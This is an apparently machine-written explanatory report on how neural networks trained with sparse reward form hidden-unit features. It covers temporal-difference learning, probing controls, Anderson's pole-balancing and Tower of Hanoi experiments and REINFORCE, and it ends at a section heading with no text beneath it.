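# How neural networks form internal concepts when trained on sparse reward

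## What it means for reward to produce a concept

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving scores for the results. The program is called the agent, and what it acts on is its environment. In most current systems, an artificial neural network chooses the agent's actions. The network is a large collection of simple numerical units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, change during training. Researchers have found units in such networks that respond to things nobody labelled, such as a pole beginning to fall, a threatened chess piece or a closed door, even when the only score was a win or a loss at the end. Explaining this requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, an account of how a single score can change weights deep inside a network, and a standard for deciding when a network has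 a concept.

### Acting for reward

At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a maze on a 15 by 15 grid, where they could move in four directions. Reaching the goal square gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave 0. Reward that is zero almost everywhere is called sparse. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every action gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which actions are better.

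Training adjusts the agent to increase its return, the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.99. If the only reward is 1 for entering the goal, an agent that gets there on its tenth move starts with a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, while one that takes fifty moves starts with about 0.61. Discounting therefore makes the shorter route better, even though the reward is the same.

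The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it under its current policy. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes values as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. This hints at where concepts might come from, because to predict a win forty moves away, a network has to pick out the features of the current position that predict it.

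Many systems divide the work between an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the return. Suppose the critic predicts 0.60 for the agent's current square, and the agent moves to a square where the critic predicts 0.80 and receives no reward. The temporal-difference error is the reward just received plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction. Here it is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.60, or about 0.19. Because the error is positive, the critic raises its prediction for the old square and the actor makes that move more likely there. The maze agents instead used one network that predicted a return for each possible action, and they usually took the action with the highest prediction.

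### A grade instead of an answer

In supervised learning, each training example comes with a label that gives the right answer, such as "7" for an image or "defaulted" for an applicant. A reward only grades the answer the learner gave. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare learning from reward to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. Each reading measures the signal where you are standing, but doesn't show where the best spot is or even which way to step next.

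Anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement-learning task by giving more reward for smaller errors, but Barto and Dietterich argue that there is no general way to do the reverse. To find out which of two actions is better, a learner has to try both. Its own behaviour also determines which situations it meets. In their example, a program that learns to steer by copying a skilled driver gets no examples of a car with two wheels off the road, so it has nothing to copy after a single mistake. A program that learns from reward drives off the road, is penalised, and can learn to avoid the positions that lead there.

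In chess, the reward is about as sparse as it can be, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. The critic makes up for this somewhat by using its own prediction one step later as a target at every step. Early in training those predictions are almost useless, and they improve only as real results propagate back through them.

### Hidden units

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by its own number, called a weight, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the simplest version, the unit outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Units form layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs.

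A stairway lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and is on when exactly one switch is up. A network receives the switch positions as two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for up and 0 for down, and should output 1 when the lamp is on. A single unit cannot do this with any weights. *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (Anderson, 1986) explains that such a unit can only divide its inputs with one straight line. If the four switch settings are drawn as the corners of a square, the two "on" settings are diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the two "off" settings.

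Adding one unit, h, between the inputs and the output lets the network get all four cases right. h outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is above zero, which happens only when both switches are up, and the output unit computes x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5. The result is −0.5 with both switches down, 0.5 with one up, and −0.5 with both up. The task doesn't require a detector of "both up", but having one helps the network compute the answer. Researchers call h a hidden unit because it sits between input and output and no one specifies its response. They call the property it responds to a feature.

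Anderson had a reservation about the word "feature" because people tend to expect a feature to be something they can grasp, such as a colour or a shape, and what a hidden unit learns may be nothing of the kind. He preferred "intermediate-level concepts", which lie between input and decision and need not mean anything to a human. This report follows a stricter usage, in which an "internal concept" is a feature that matches a describable property of the world and that the network uses.

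Someone could set the lamp network's weights by hand, but for larger networks training has to find them, and for a long time it could not. According to LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations*, the early learning rules reduced the error of each unit's response, but a hidden unit's error could not be defined because its response corresponds to nothing observable from outside the network.

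Backpropagation gets around this by working backwards from the output. It needs units whose output varies smoothly, so an S-shaped curve replaces the hard threshold. If the output is too high when both switches are up, raising h would lower it, because the connection from h has a weight of −2. Raising the weight from x₁ to h would raise h, because x₁ is 1. Multiplying these two effects gives the effect of the x₁-to-h weight on the final output, and therefore whether to raise or lower that weight. The same multiplication extends through any number of layers.

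If the connection from h to the output is close to zero, the weights leading into h hardly change, because their update is multiplied by that connection. Anderson noted that with gradient methods, which include backpropagation, a hidden unit learns little until it has some influence on an output. So a feature probably starts as a unit that, by chance, already has a slight influence on the output.

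### Credit across time and credit across layers

When a long game ends in a win, two questions about credit arise. Temporal credit assignment means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for the win. Structural credit assignment means working out which weights, in which layers, deserve credit for choosing those actions. Anderson illustrates both with chess, where credit has to reach the right moves first and then the right parts of the system that chose each move.

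The temporal problem is old. Pignatelli and colleagues quote the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". They also give a toy example of misassigned credit. An agent makes a series of two-way choices and receives a reward of 1 if it ends up at a particular square, but only the first choice affects whether it gets there. A learner that credits every action before the reward will also reinforce the later moves, which made no difference. These errors average out only over many attempts, as the same moves also turn up in failures.

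The structural problem is hard because layers interact. Anderson observes that a change in one layer can strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect of a change in another.

The standard tools are temporal-difference learning for the first problem and backpropagation for the second, and *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) still presents them as the canonical pair. It adds that structural methods have trouble linking causes and effects across time steps unless something else, such as a memory in the network or temporal-difference learning, carries information between them. In a network that learns from reward, the learning rule replaces the output error with a measure of how much better or worse things went than the critic predicted, because no one supplies a correct output. Backpropagation then finds the weights that made the chosen action likely and shifts them in proportion to this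 measure. A hidden unit therefore changes according to whether its activity helped produce actions that turned out well, and the reward carries no other information about what the unit should respond to.

### Three tests for a concept

Suppose a researcher suspects that a maze agent's network has a concept of "wall ahead". The researcher can look for evidence with three tests, each harder to pass than the last.

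The weakest test uses a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how researchers keep the trained network's weights fixed, record one layer's activity over many inputs, and train a small separate classifier to predict the property from that activity. If the classifier does well, the property is readable from the layer. But a score on its own, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's hypothetical example, can't be judged high or low.

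In the lamp network, for example, a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, can read "both switches up" from h. It can also read this from the raw inputs, because x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive only when both switches are up, so its success on h is no evidence of what training did. No linear probe can read "exactly one switch up" from the raw inputs, but one can still succeed on a network that has learned nothing. If we add a handful of hidden units with random weights, one of them will quite likely respond to only one of the four switch settings, which is enough for the probe to work.

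Running the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network therefore provides two controls. Belinkov reports several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from random features, so only what a probe recovers beyond that counts as evidence that training produced the concept.

Another control measures how much the probe can learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word an arbitrary label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the arbitrary one. In one comparison, probes identified parts of speech about as accurately from a random representation as from a layer of the language model ELMo. Accuracy alone would have suggested that training had added nothing, but selectivity was much higher for the ELMo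 layer.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to this design because a word like "love" always has the same label in the arbitrary task, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor stand-in for language. The disagreement stems from different views of what a probe is for. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most powerful probe available to measure how much information a layer holds. But a powerful enough probe recovers anything computable from the input, as *Excess Separability* (2026) also notes in its summary of the field. A simpler probe seems better for studying concepts, because the question is whether the network has put the property into a form that its own next layer could easily use.

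A probe's failure is also weak evidence, because a linear probe that finds nothing shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that layer. Hewitt and Liang's control is difficult to apply to agents in games and mazes, since it depends on having words to relabel, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend it much beyond them. Researchers can still use the raw input and the untrained network as baselines in every case.

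A harder test is whether particular units respond selectively, meaning that they are active when the property is present and inactive when it is absent, across situations that otherwise differ. This test doesn't use a probe, which removes the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computed the property. But if the researcher searches ten thousand units for the best match, one may fit by chance. The match therefore has to hold in new situations, including ones that separate the property from whatever usually accompanies it, because a unit that is active near walls may be responding to dark pixels.

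Even a perfect match doesn't show that the network uses the unit. The lamp network could have a second hidden unit that also detects "both up" but has a weight of zero to the output. That unit would pass both tests so far, but the output wouldn't depend on it. Belinkov describes similar cases in practice, where he and two colleagues trained models on data in which a property didn't help with the task, and probes still learned to predict the property.

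The strongest test is therefore an intervention, which changes the internal activity to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. If h is held at 0 while both switches are up, the output unit's sum becomes 1.5, and the network wrongly classifies the lamp as on. If h is held at 1 with one switch up, the network wrongly classifies the lamp as off. The direction of the change matters because almost any large disturbance will make a network perform worse.

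Interventions on real networks have given mixed answers about whether a network uses the information a probe can read from it, as two results discussed by Belinkov show. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activity, and the model improved on sentences designed to test agreement. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activity and found that removing a property a probe could read very well did not always do much harm. A claim that reward has produced a concept therefore needs evidence both that the concept can be read from the network's activity and that the network uses it.

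The distinction also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A reward determines which outcomes training reinforces, but not which concept the network uses to reach them. Anderson remarked that the outside evaluator generally has no information about what the hidden units should do. In the maze used by Wang and colleagues, the input showed the agent's position but not the goal's. A person would describe the task as finding the goal, but a feature for closeness to one fixed square earns the same reward, and the difference shows only when the goal moves. A probe may not reveal the substitution, because researchers can probe only for properties they have already thought of.

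## Balancing a pole: a hidden feature built from a failure signal

A network that learns to balance a simulated pole on a cart is a small but complete example of building a feature from sparse reward. A hinge joins the bottom of the pole to the cart, which runs along a short, straight track, and the pole can fall only left or right. Fifty times a second, a controller pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. It must push every time, so even a perfectly upright pole soon starts to tip.

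Four numbers describe the cart and pole: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The reward is −1 when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the middle of the track, and 0 at every other step. This signal does not favour a vertical pole over one leaning at 11 degrees. *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* (Jervis and Fallside, 1992) reports a trial of an early controller on a physical pole and describes balancing as a by-product of avoiding the failure signal.

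### Regions drawn by hand

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) described a controller with an actor and a critic, each a single unit with no hidden layer. The designers divided the range of each measurement into intervals, and the combinations of intervals made 162 regions. The cart and pole were always in exactly one region, so the input for that region was 1 and the other 161 were 0. Each unit's weighted sum was therefore just the weight for the current region. In effect, the critic was a table of predictions and the actor was a table of preferences for left or right, with one entry per region.

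Selfridge, Sutton and Barto report in *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985) that the system typically needed only about 70 attempts before it balanced the pole for 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes. But people had already done part of the work. They had chosen the features by dividing the possible situations into regions, and the system treated all situations in a region alike. Anderson points out in his dissertation that a region can be too large, so that situations inside it need opposite pushes, or too small, so that the system has to learn the same lesson separately in many neighbouring regions.

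A year after the dissertation, Anderson's *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations* reported an experiment that replaced the hand-made regions with hidden units. The networks received the four measurements themselves, rescaled to run roughly from 0 to 1, and a fifth input fixed at 0.5. Anderson deliberately made the task harder by not centring the measurements on zero. If they were centred on zero, reversing their signs would reverse the sign of their weighted sum, so whatever a network learned about a pole falling right would carry over correctly to a pole falling left.

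### Two networks and one error

The critic and the actor are separate networks, each with five hidden units and one output unit. In the critic, hidden unit i passes its weighted sum through an S-shaped curve g, which keeps its output yᵢ between 0 and 1:

yᵢ = g(aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢ₅x₅), where g(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The output unit then combines the inputs and the hidden units into v, the predicted return:

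v = b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅ + c₁y₁ + … + c₅y₅

The measurements reach the output both directly and through the hidden units. Since the only reward is −1 at failure, correct predictions lie between −1 and 0. Anderson used a discount factor γ of 0.9, so a failure that is certain to occur in n steps has a value of −0.9ⁿ⁻¹. A prediction of −0.4 corresponds to failure in about ten steps, or a fifth of a second. A failure one second away has a value of only about −0.006, so the critic's predictions cover only a very short time ahead.

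After each push, the temporal-difference error δ compares the new prediction, v′, with the old one:

δ = r + γv′ − v

Failure ends the attempt, so there is no next prediction and δ = −1 − v. The simulation then restarts the cart and pole in a random position. Anderson set δ to 0 for the restart because no push caused the change in position. He also computed v and v′ with the same weights, so that a difference between them reflects a change in the pole, not in the network.

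The actor has the same structure with its own weights. Its hidden units have outputs z₁ to z₅, and its output is p, the probability of pushing right:

p = g(e₁x₁ + … + e₅x₅ + f₁z₁ + … + f₅z₅)

Let q be 1 if the actor pushed right and 0 if it pushed left. The same δ then changes all 70 weights in the two networks:

| Weights | Change in the critic | Change in the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output | βδxⱼ | ρδ(q − p)xⱼ |
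| Hidden unit to output | βδyᵢ | ρδ(q − p)zᵢ |
| Input to hidden unit | βₕδyᵢ(1 − yᵢ)sgn(cᵢ)xⱼ | ρₕδ(q − p)zᵢ(1 − zᵢ)sgn(fᵢ)xⱼ |

Here β, βₕ, ρ and ρₕ are learning rates, which Anderson set to 0.2, 0.05, 1.0 and 0.2. As in the maze, a positive δ raises the critic's last prediction and makes the actor's last choice more likely. The factor q − p makes the actor's change larger when the push was unusual.

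Barto (1995) explains in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that the critic lets the actor learn to do well over the long run. The actor responds only to the immediate signal δ, but δ includes the critic's prediction of later reward.

The rule in the last row of the table is close to backpropagation. The factor yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) is the slope of the S-shaped curve, as backpropagation requires. It is largest when the unit is half on and nearly zero when the unit is almost fully on or off. But backpropagation would also multiply by the outgoing weight cᵢ, whereas Anderson used only the weight's sign, sgn(cᵢ), which is +1 or −1. A hidden unit with almost no influence on the output can therefore learn as fast as any other.

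Anderson chose the sign rule because earlier tests suggested that it made learning less sensitive to the learning rate. He did not analyse how closely the combined method follows the gradient of expected reward, so it is justified only by its results. Hidden units can also learn from reward without any error passed back through the layers.

### Two steps by hand

Suppose the pole leans 4.8 degrees to the right, which makes the angle input (4.8 + 12) / 24 = 0.7. The critic predicts −0.4. The actor pushes right, which moves the cart back under the pole, and the critic predicts −0.2 for the new situation. These are round numbers, since one push would rarely change the prediction so much. The reward is 0, so

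δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) − (−0.4) = 0.22

The push counts as a good one even though the reward was the same 0 as on any other ordinary step. If a step from a prediction of −0.4 ends in failure instead, then

δ = −1 − (−0.4) = −0.6

This is smaller than the full penalty of −1 because the critic had partly predicted the failure.

To follow the error of 0.22 into a hidden weight, take a critic unit whose output is 0.6 and whose outgoing weight is positive. Its weight from the angle input changes by

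0.05 × 0.22 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) × 1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.0018

The next time the pole leans this way, the unit will be slightly more active and the critic will predict a slightly higher return. With the failure error of −0.6, the same weight would fall by about 0.005. If the unit's outgoing weight were negative, both weight changes would reverse.

All weights started at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. If this unit's outgoing weight were 0.05, exact backpropagation would have changed the hidden weight by only 0.00009, a twentieth as much as the sign rule did. The sign rule therefore helps new units learn faster at first. It also limits changes to units that already have a large outgoing weight.

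Suppose the actor pushed right, which had a probability of 0.7. The direct weight from the angle input to the output then rises by 1.0 × 0.22 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.046. If the actor had made the less likely push, to the left, and got the same positive error, that weight would have fallen by about 0.11.

At first these rules have almost nothing to work on. In a sample Anderson printed from the start of one run, the critic predicted 0.00 for each of the nine steps before the first failure and about −0.03 just after it. Later failures lower the predictions for the situations just before them. Entering one of those situations then produces a negative error even if the pole is still up, which lowers the prediction one step earlier. Low predictions spread backwards in this way, but because both networks are learning at once, many early pushes get the wrong credit.

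### Sixteen steps or forty minutes

Anderson chose learning rates from about 30 sets he tried, then compared networks with and without hidden units in ten runs of 500,000 steps each. Random pushing kept the pole up for about 12 steps per attempt, or a quarter of a second. Training raised this to only about 16 steps without hidden units, but to an average of 120,000 with them. That is 40 minutes at 50 steps a second (the paper's figure of 24 minutes is a mistake). The network without hidden units failed about 27,000 times per run, compared with about 8,000 for the network that had them.

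For about the first 5,000 attempts, the two-layer system improved only slowly, which Anderson attributes to the time it took to form useful features. After that, it quickly became at least a hundred times better than the one-layer system. A sample run that Anderson included with his program shows the same pattern. In successive blocks of 1,000 attempts, the pole stayed up for an average of 13, 17, 15 and then 28 steps. On attempt 4,638 it stayed up for an hour, at which point the program stopped. A graph of balancing time would have shown little sign that useful features were forming inside the network.

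The results also depended on the learning rates, and Anderson noted that small changes in them made a considerable difference. In the dissertation, where three of the four rates were two to four times higher or lower, the two-layer system averaged only about 11,000 steps at the end of its runs. The final attempts in those ten runs ranged from 88 to 28,407 steps.

The network with hidden units needed thousands of failures to learn the task, while the 1983 controller, with its hand-made regions, needed about 70. Part of the difference comes from the starting positions. The 1983 system began every attempt with the pole upright and the cart in the middle of the track, whereas Anderson's random starts were sometimes only a few steps from failure. The rest is probably because the network had to discover the features itself.

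### Why the critic needed a hidden unit

A good critic for this task should predict a value near 0 when the pole is upright and still, and a lower value when the pole is falling either way. No weighted sum of the inputs can do this. An upright, motionless pole is midway between one falling left and one falling right at the same speed, so a weighted sum's prediction for the upright pole must be the average of its predictions for the two falls. If it predicts −0.5 for both falls, it must also predict −0.5 for the upright pole.

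The one-layer critic avoided this conflict by predicting nearly the same value in every state. The weights that Anderson printed for one such run give predictions between about −0.1 and −0.2, almost regardless of what the pole is doing. With a constant prediction of −0.16, every ordinary step has an error of 0.016 and a failure has an error of −0.84. Every push before the last is reinforced slightly and by the same amount, and only the last push is penalized, even though the mistake may have come much earlier and the last push may have been correct.

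This damaged the actor too. In that run, the one-layer actor correctly learned to push in the direction of the fall, but it adjusted for the cart's position along the track in the opposite way to what balancing requires.

With hidden units, the critic did learn a ridge of high predictions with low predictions on both sides. One hidden unit made this possible. Anderson summarised it as a rule that a large angle and a large angular velocity together mean "falling to the right". He added that this phrase was only an illustrative label, and that the system had no understanding of "falling" or "right".

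The hidden unit raised the critic's prediction, even though its label describes a pole falling to the right, which is a bad state. The direct connections from the inputs steadily lowered the prediction as the pole went from falling left to falling right. The hidden unit's contribution increased over the same range, but mostly in the left half, so the combined prediction rose until the pole was upright and declined after that.

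The dissertation lists every weight from a run in which one critic unit had the same role, so we can calculate what the unit did. The table below gives the results for a cart stationary in the middle of the track. "Falling" means leaning 12 degrees and rotating at about 115 degrees a second. The last column shows the results of an intervention that fixes the unit's output at 0.96, its value for an upright pole, and changes nothing else.

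| Pole | Unit's output | Critic's prediction | Prediction with the unit fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling left | 0.79 | −0.48 | 0.68 |
| Upright and still | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Falling right | 0.99 | −0.39 | −0.61 |

If the unit did not vary, the critic would predict a better outcome for a pole falling left than for an upright one, and an actor trained on those predictions would learn to tip the pole left. The critic therefore uses the unit, and being used is the hardest test for a concept to pass.

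It is less clear whether Anderson's label describes what the unit detects. In this run, the unit's output hardly changed between an upright pole and one falling right, so "not falling left" would be a better description. That description is still too narrow, because the unit also responded to the cart. When the pole is upright and still but the cart is at the left end of the track, moving left at 1.5 metres a second, the same weights produce a unit output of 0.86 and a critic prediction of −0.25. If the pole is also falling left, the unit's output drops to 0.48.

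The unit seems to track something like "not heading for failure on the left", whether that failure would come from the pole falling or the cart running out of track. A person would probably treat these as two different problems, but the reward was −1 for both, and one hidden unit helped to predict both.

The need for this unit also depended on how Anderson set up the experiment. He left out eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent inputs that let one failure change the weights behind several earlier pushes. In preliminary tests, he had found that a one-layer actor with these traces could learn to balance fairly well from the failure signal alone, without a critic. He removed them to make the system rely more on the critic, because he wanted to study learning in hidden units. So the experiment shows that sparse reward can produce a useful feature, but not that pole balancing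 always requires one.

### A feature the actor stopped needing

The actor has an easier problem than the critic because it only has to separate situations that need a push to the right from those that need a push to the left. For small angles, a single straight boundary does this well. A weighted sum is therefore enough, and in principle the actor needs no hidden units. Actors and critics also need different features in much larger modern networks.

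One of the actor's hidden units nevertheless learned a feature. In the run with the printed weights, this feature was very similar to the critic's, although the two networks shared no hidden units. But removing the unit's connection to the output, and adding a constant to make up for its usual contribution, hardly changed which pushes the actor chose. A researcher who looked only at when the unit was active could easily have concluded that the actor based its decisions on the feature.

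Anderson suggested that the feature may have helped early in training and then become redundant as the direct weights from the inputs came to do the same job. The dissertation contains some support for this, since an actor without hidden units, paired with a critic that had them, also learned to balance, but more slowly. Anderson had not followed the actor's weights through training, which he said would be necessary to confirm the explanation.

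He also expected the hidden features to help with tasks other than the one that produced them. If a piston replaced the motor that pushes the cart, the old pushes might be wrong, but a unit that detects a fall could still be useful. He did not have time to test this.

Selfridge, Sutton and Barto had found that the 1983 system could carry training over from one task to another. After learning to balance the standard pole, it needed 20 further failures to adapt to a pole ten times as heavy, compared with 86 when it started from scratch. But that system had fixed regions and no hidden units, so it carried over only the predictions and preferences stored for each region.

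### Bottlenecks in a puzzle

Anderson also applied the method to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and, in his version, three disks of different sizes. The player must move all the disks from the first peg to the third, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This version has 27 possible positions, and the shortest solution takes seven moves.

The reward was less sparse than for the pole. The system received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other move, and only the actor received an extra −1 for undoing its previous move. Anderson wrote that the reward at the goal would have been enough for a two-layer critic, and that he added the two penalties to shorten solutions and speed up learning.

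Random play took about 140 moves per solution. With a one-layer critic, the system reduced this to about 30 but never reliably found the shortest route. That critic had learned little more than that having the largest disk on the third peg is good. When the critic had ten hidden units and the actor still had none, nine of the ten runs ended with a seven-move solution.

Several of the critic's hidden units had formed recognisable features, and two of them seemed to mark bottlenecks. The largest disk can move from one peg to another only when both smaller disks are on the remaining peg. The 27 positions therefore form three groups, one for each location of the largest disk, and only one move connects each pair of groups. A wrong move near one of these connections can add many moves to the solution. One hidden unit was most active in three positions just outside the group that contains the goal,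 and it raised the critic's prediction for them. If the largest disk was on the second peg, this steered the search towards the one position from which that disk could move to the third peg.

The network appears to have formed a concept of a bottleneck without being given one, and a person studying the puzzle might also find that concept useful. But the evidence for it is weaker than for the pole unit. Anderson inferred each unit's role from when it was active and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. He suggested removing the features one at a time to check these interpretations, but did not report doing so.

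Other units were specific to the task. One was active in every position except the first four on the shortest route and one nearby position. It lowered the critic's prediction wherever it was active, so the start of that route was rated higher relative to the positions beside it. Such a unit is useful only for one starting position and one goal, and Anderson expected that if the goal moved, what both networks had learned would become a hindrance.

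With the extra penalty, the actor learned to avoid undoing its last move. It learned this separately for each of the six possible moves, such as "first peg to second", through a large negative weight from each move to its opposite. Learning not to reverse one move did not discourage it from reversing the other five. The actor had therefore not learned the general idea of an inverse move, though someone watching it play might think it had.

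## Sorting inputs when told only right or wrong

Pole balancing involves both temporal and structural credit assignment, but a classification task can involve only the structural kind. Suppose a network receives an image of a handwritten digit, guesses the digit, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Only that one guess can have earned the reward, but thousands of hidden units may have influenced it, and the reward doesn't show which of them helped.

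Researchers have tried three main ways to turn this single reward into a change for every weight. One is to let every unit behave randomly and send them all the same reward. Another is to compute an error at the chosen output and backpropagate it. The third, a compromise designed with the brain in mind, broadcasts the error to every unit and uses separate feedback to mark the units that led to the choice.

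### What a mark reveals

One bit of information settles a question that has two equally likely answers. A label identifying one of ten equally likely digits provides log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A right-or-wrong mark provides much less on average if the network is guessing at random. One guess in ten is right, which reveals the digit and provides 3.32 bits. Each of the other nine rules out only one digit, which provides log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits. The average is 0.47 bits per guess, about a seventh of what the label provides.

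With 200 equally likely classes, being told whether a random guess is right provides 0.045 bits on average, while a label provides 7.64, about 170 times as much. With two classes, both provide the same amount, because "wrong" means that the other answer is right.

These figures apply only to random guessing. Once the network is right about half the time, each mark carries one bit, the most a yes-or-no signal can carry.

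### The same reward for every unit

In Anderson's pole balancer, only the actor's output was random. If every hidden unit's output is random too, each unit can learn from the reward the same way the actor does. Barto and Michael Jordan trained layered networks with a rule of this kind in 1987. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) described a general class of such rules and named it REINFORCE.

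Suppose a unit's output u is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The weight from input xⱼ then changes by

Δwⱼ = η r (u − p) xⱼ, where p = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here r is the reward, η (eta) is the learning rate, and g is the S-shaped curve from the pole balancer. If the unit outputs 1 and a reward follows, the weights on its active inputs rise, so it becomes more likely to output 1 for the same input. If it outputs 0 and a reward follows, those weights fall. Without a reward, the weights don't change.

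A unit will often get credit for a reward that it did nothing to earn, but these errors cancel on average. For a given input, let R₁ be the average reward when the unit outputs 1 and R₀ the average when it outputs 0, while the other units behave as they currently do. With probability p the unit outputs 1, and the average change is then ηR₁(1 − p)xⱼ. With probability 1 − p it outputs 0, and the average change is −ηR₀pxⱼ. Combining the two gives

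average Δwⱼ = η p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)xⱼ

The expected reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, so its slope with respect to p is R₁ − R₀. The slope of p with respect to wⱼ is p(1 − p)xⱼ. The average change in wⱼ is therefore η times the slope of the expected reward with respect to wⱼ, so on average the weight moves in the direction that improves performance. If the unit's output doesn't affect the reward, R₁ equals R₀ and the average change is zero.

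Each unit can learn without information about what the others are doing. Bartlett and Baxter (1999), in *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn*, proved that if each unit learns as though all the others were part of its environment, their separate updates are the same as those of a single learner that controls every weight.

The weight updates are noisy. Suppose a unit outputs 1 with probability 0.6, and the network is right on 50% of trials when the unit outputs 1 and 40% when it outputs 0. With an input of 1, and leaving out the learning rate, the weight changes by an average of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.024 per trial. But on any single trial it rises by 0.4, falls by 0.6 or stays the same. It takes about 180 trials for the typical error in the measured average to shrink to 0.024, the size of the average change itself.

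Subtracting a baseline from the reward helps somewhat. In this example the network's average reward is 0.46. Using r − 0.46 instead of r in the rule leaves the average change the same, because u − p averages zero, but reduces the number of trials to about 100. The remaining noise comes mostly from the other units, whose random outputs also affect whether the network is right.

This noise grows with the size of the network. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) considers the easiest case, where every unit contributes independently to the reward. The combined variation from N other units then grows as √N, while averaging over n trials divides it by √n, so the number of trials needed grows in proportion to N. Hinton compares this to everyone in the United States checking the gross national product each day to see whether they had done useful work.

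Broadcast reward can still train hidden units. Hinton reports that hidden units developed useful representations in networks using a related rule by Barto and P. Anandan. Bartlett and Baxter trained a network with eight hidden units to tell from sonar echoes whether an underwater object was a rock or a metal cylinder. Each echo consisted of 60 numbers, and the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The network reached a training error of around 10%. Because there were only two classes, the reward contained as much information as a label would have, so the only difficulty was using it to train the network.

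The experiment also used only 208 echoes, and training was slow. Bartlett and Baxter presented each training echo for 1,000 time steps on every pass through the data, partly because signals took time to travel through the network. The method's main attraction is its simplicity, since no part of the network has to calculate how one unit affects another. Le Cun, Galland and Hinton describe the same trade-off for hardware in *GEMINI*: measuring how random changes correlate with reward needs only simple circuits but is much less efficient than backpropagation, which needs more complex ones.

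### Backpropagation from the chosen output

Hidden units don't need to be random if the network can calculate their effect on the output. Anderson's actor already combined a random output with approximate backpropagation below it, and Williams showed how to combine REINFORCE with backpropagation in general.

In one version for classification, each output predicts the reward for naming its class, and the network usually names the class with the highest prediction. The error for the chosen output is δ = r − yₛ, where r is the reward and yₛ is that output's prediction. This is the temporal-difference error for a task that ends after one step. The other outputs get no error, because the reward gives no direct information about what would have happened if the network had named their classes.

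*Attention-Gated Brain Propagation*, a 2020 paper by Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema, uses a three-class example to explain how this differs from supervised learning. The table below adds numbers to that example. The right answer is class 2, but the network currently ranks class 1 highest.

| Output | Prediction | Error with a label | Error after naming class 1 | Error after naming class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
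| Class 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Class 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Class 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A label corrects all three outputs at once, but the reward after a wrong guess only lowers the prediction for the class the network guessed. Nothing directly raises the prediction for class 2 until the network guesses it.

Suppose an active hidden unit has connections of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2 to the three outputs. When the network wrongly chooses class 1, backpropagation multiplies the error at that output by the unit's connection to it, giving the unit an error of −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.30. The unit's incoming weights then change in proportion to this error and to their inputs. This makes the unit less active for this input, because it had pushed the network towards a wrong answer. A hidden unit with no path to the first output would not change, whereas broadcast reward would have changed it at random.

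With a label, the hidden unit's error would be −0.60, the sum of −0.30 from class 1, −0.28 from class 2 and −0.02 from class 3. If the network selected each class once before changing any weights, the unit's three errors would add up to the same total. The reward can therefore provide everything a label does, but this method requires presenting each image once per class.

### Feedback that marks the responsible units

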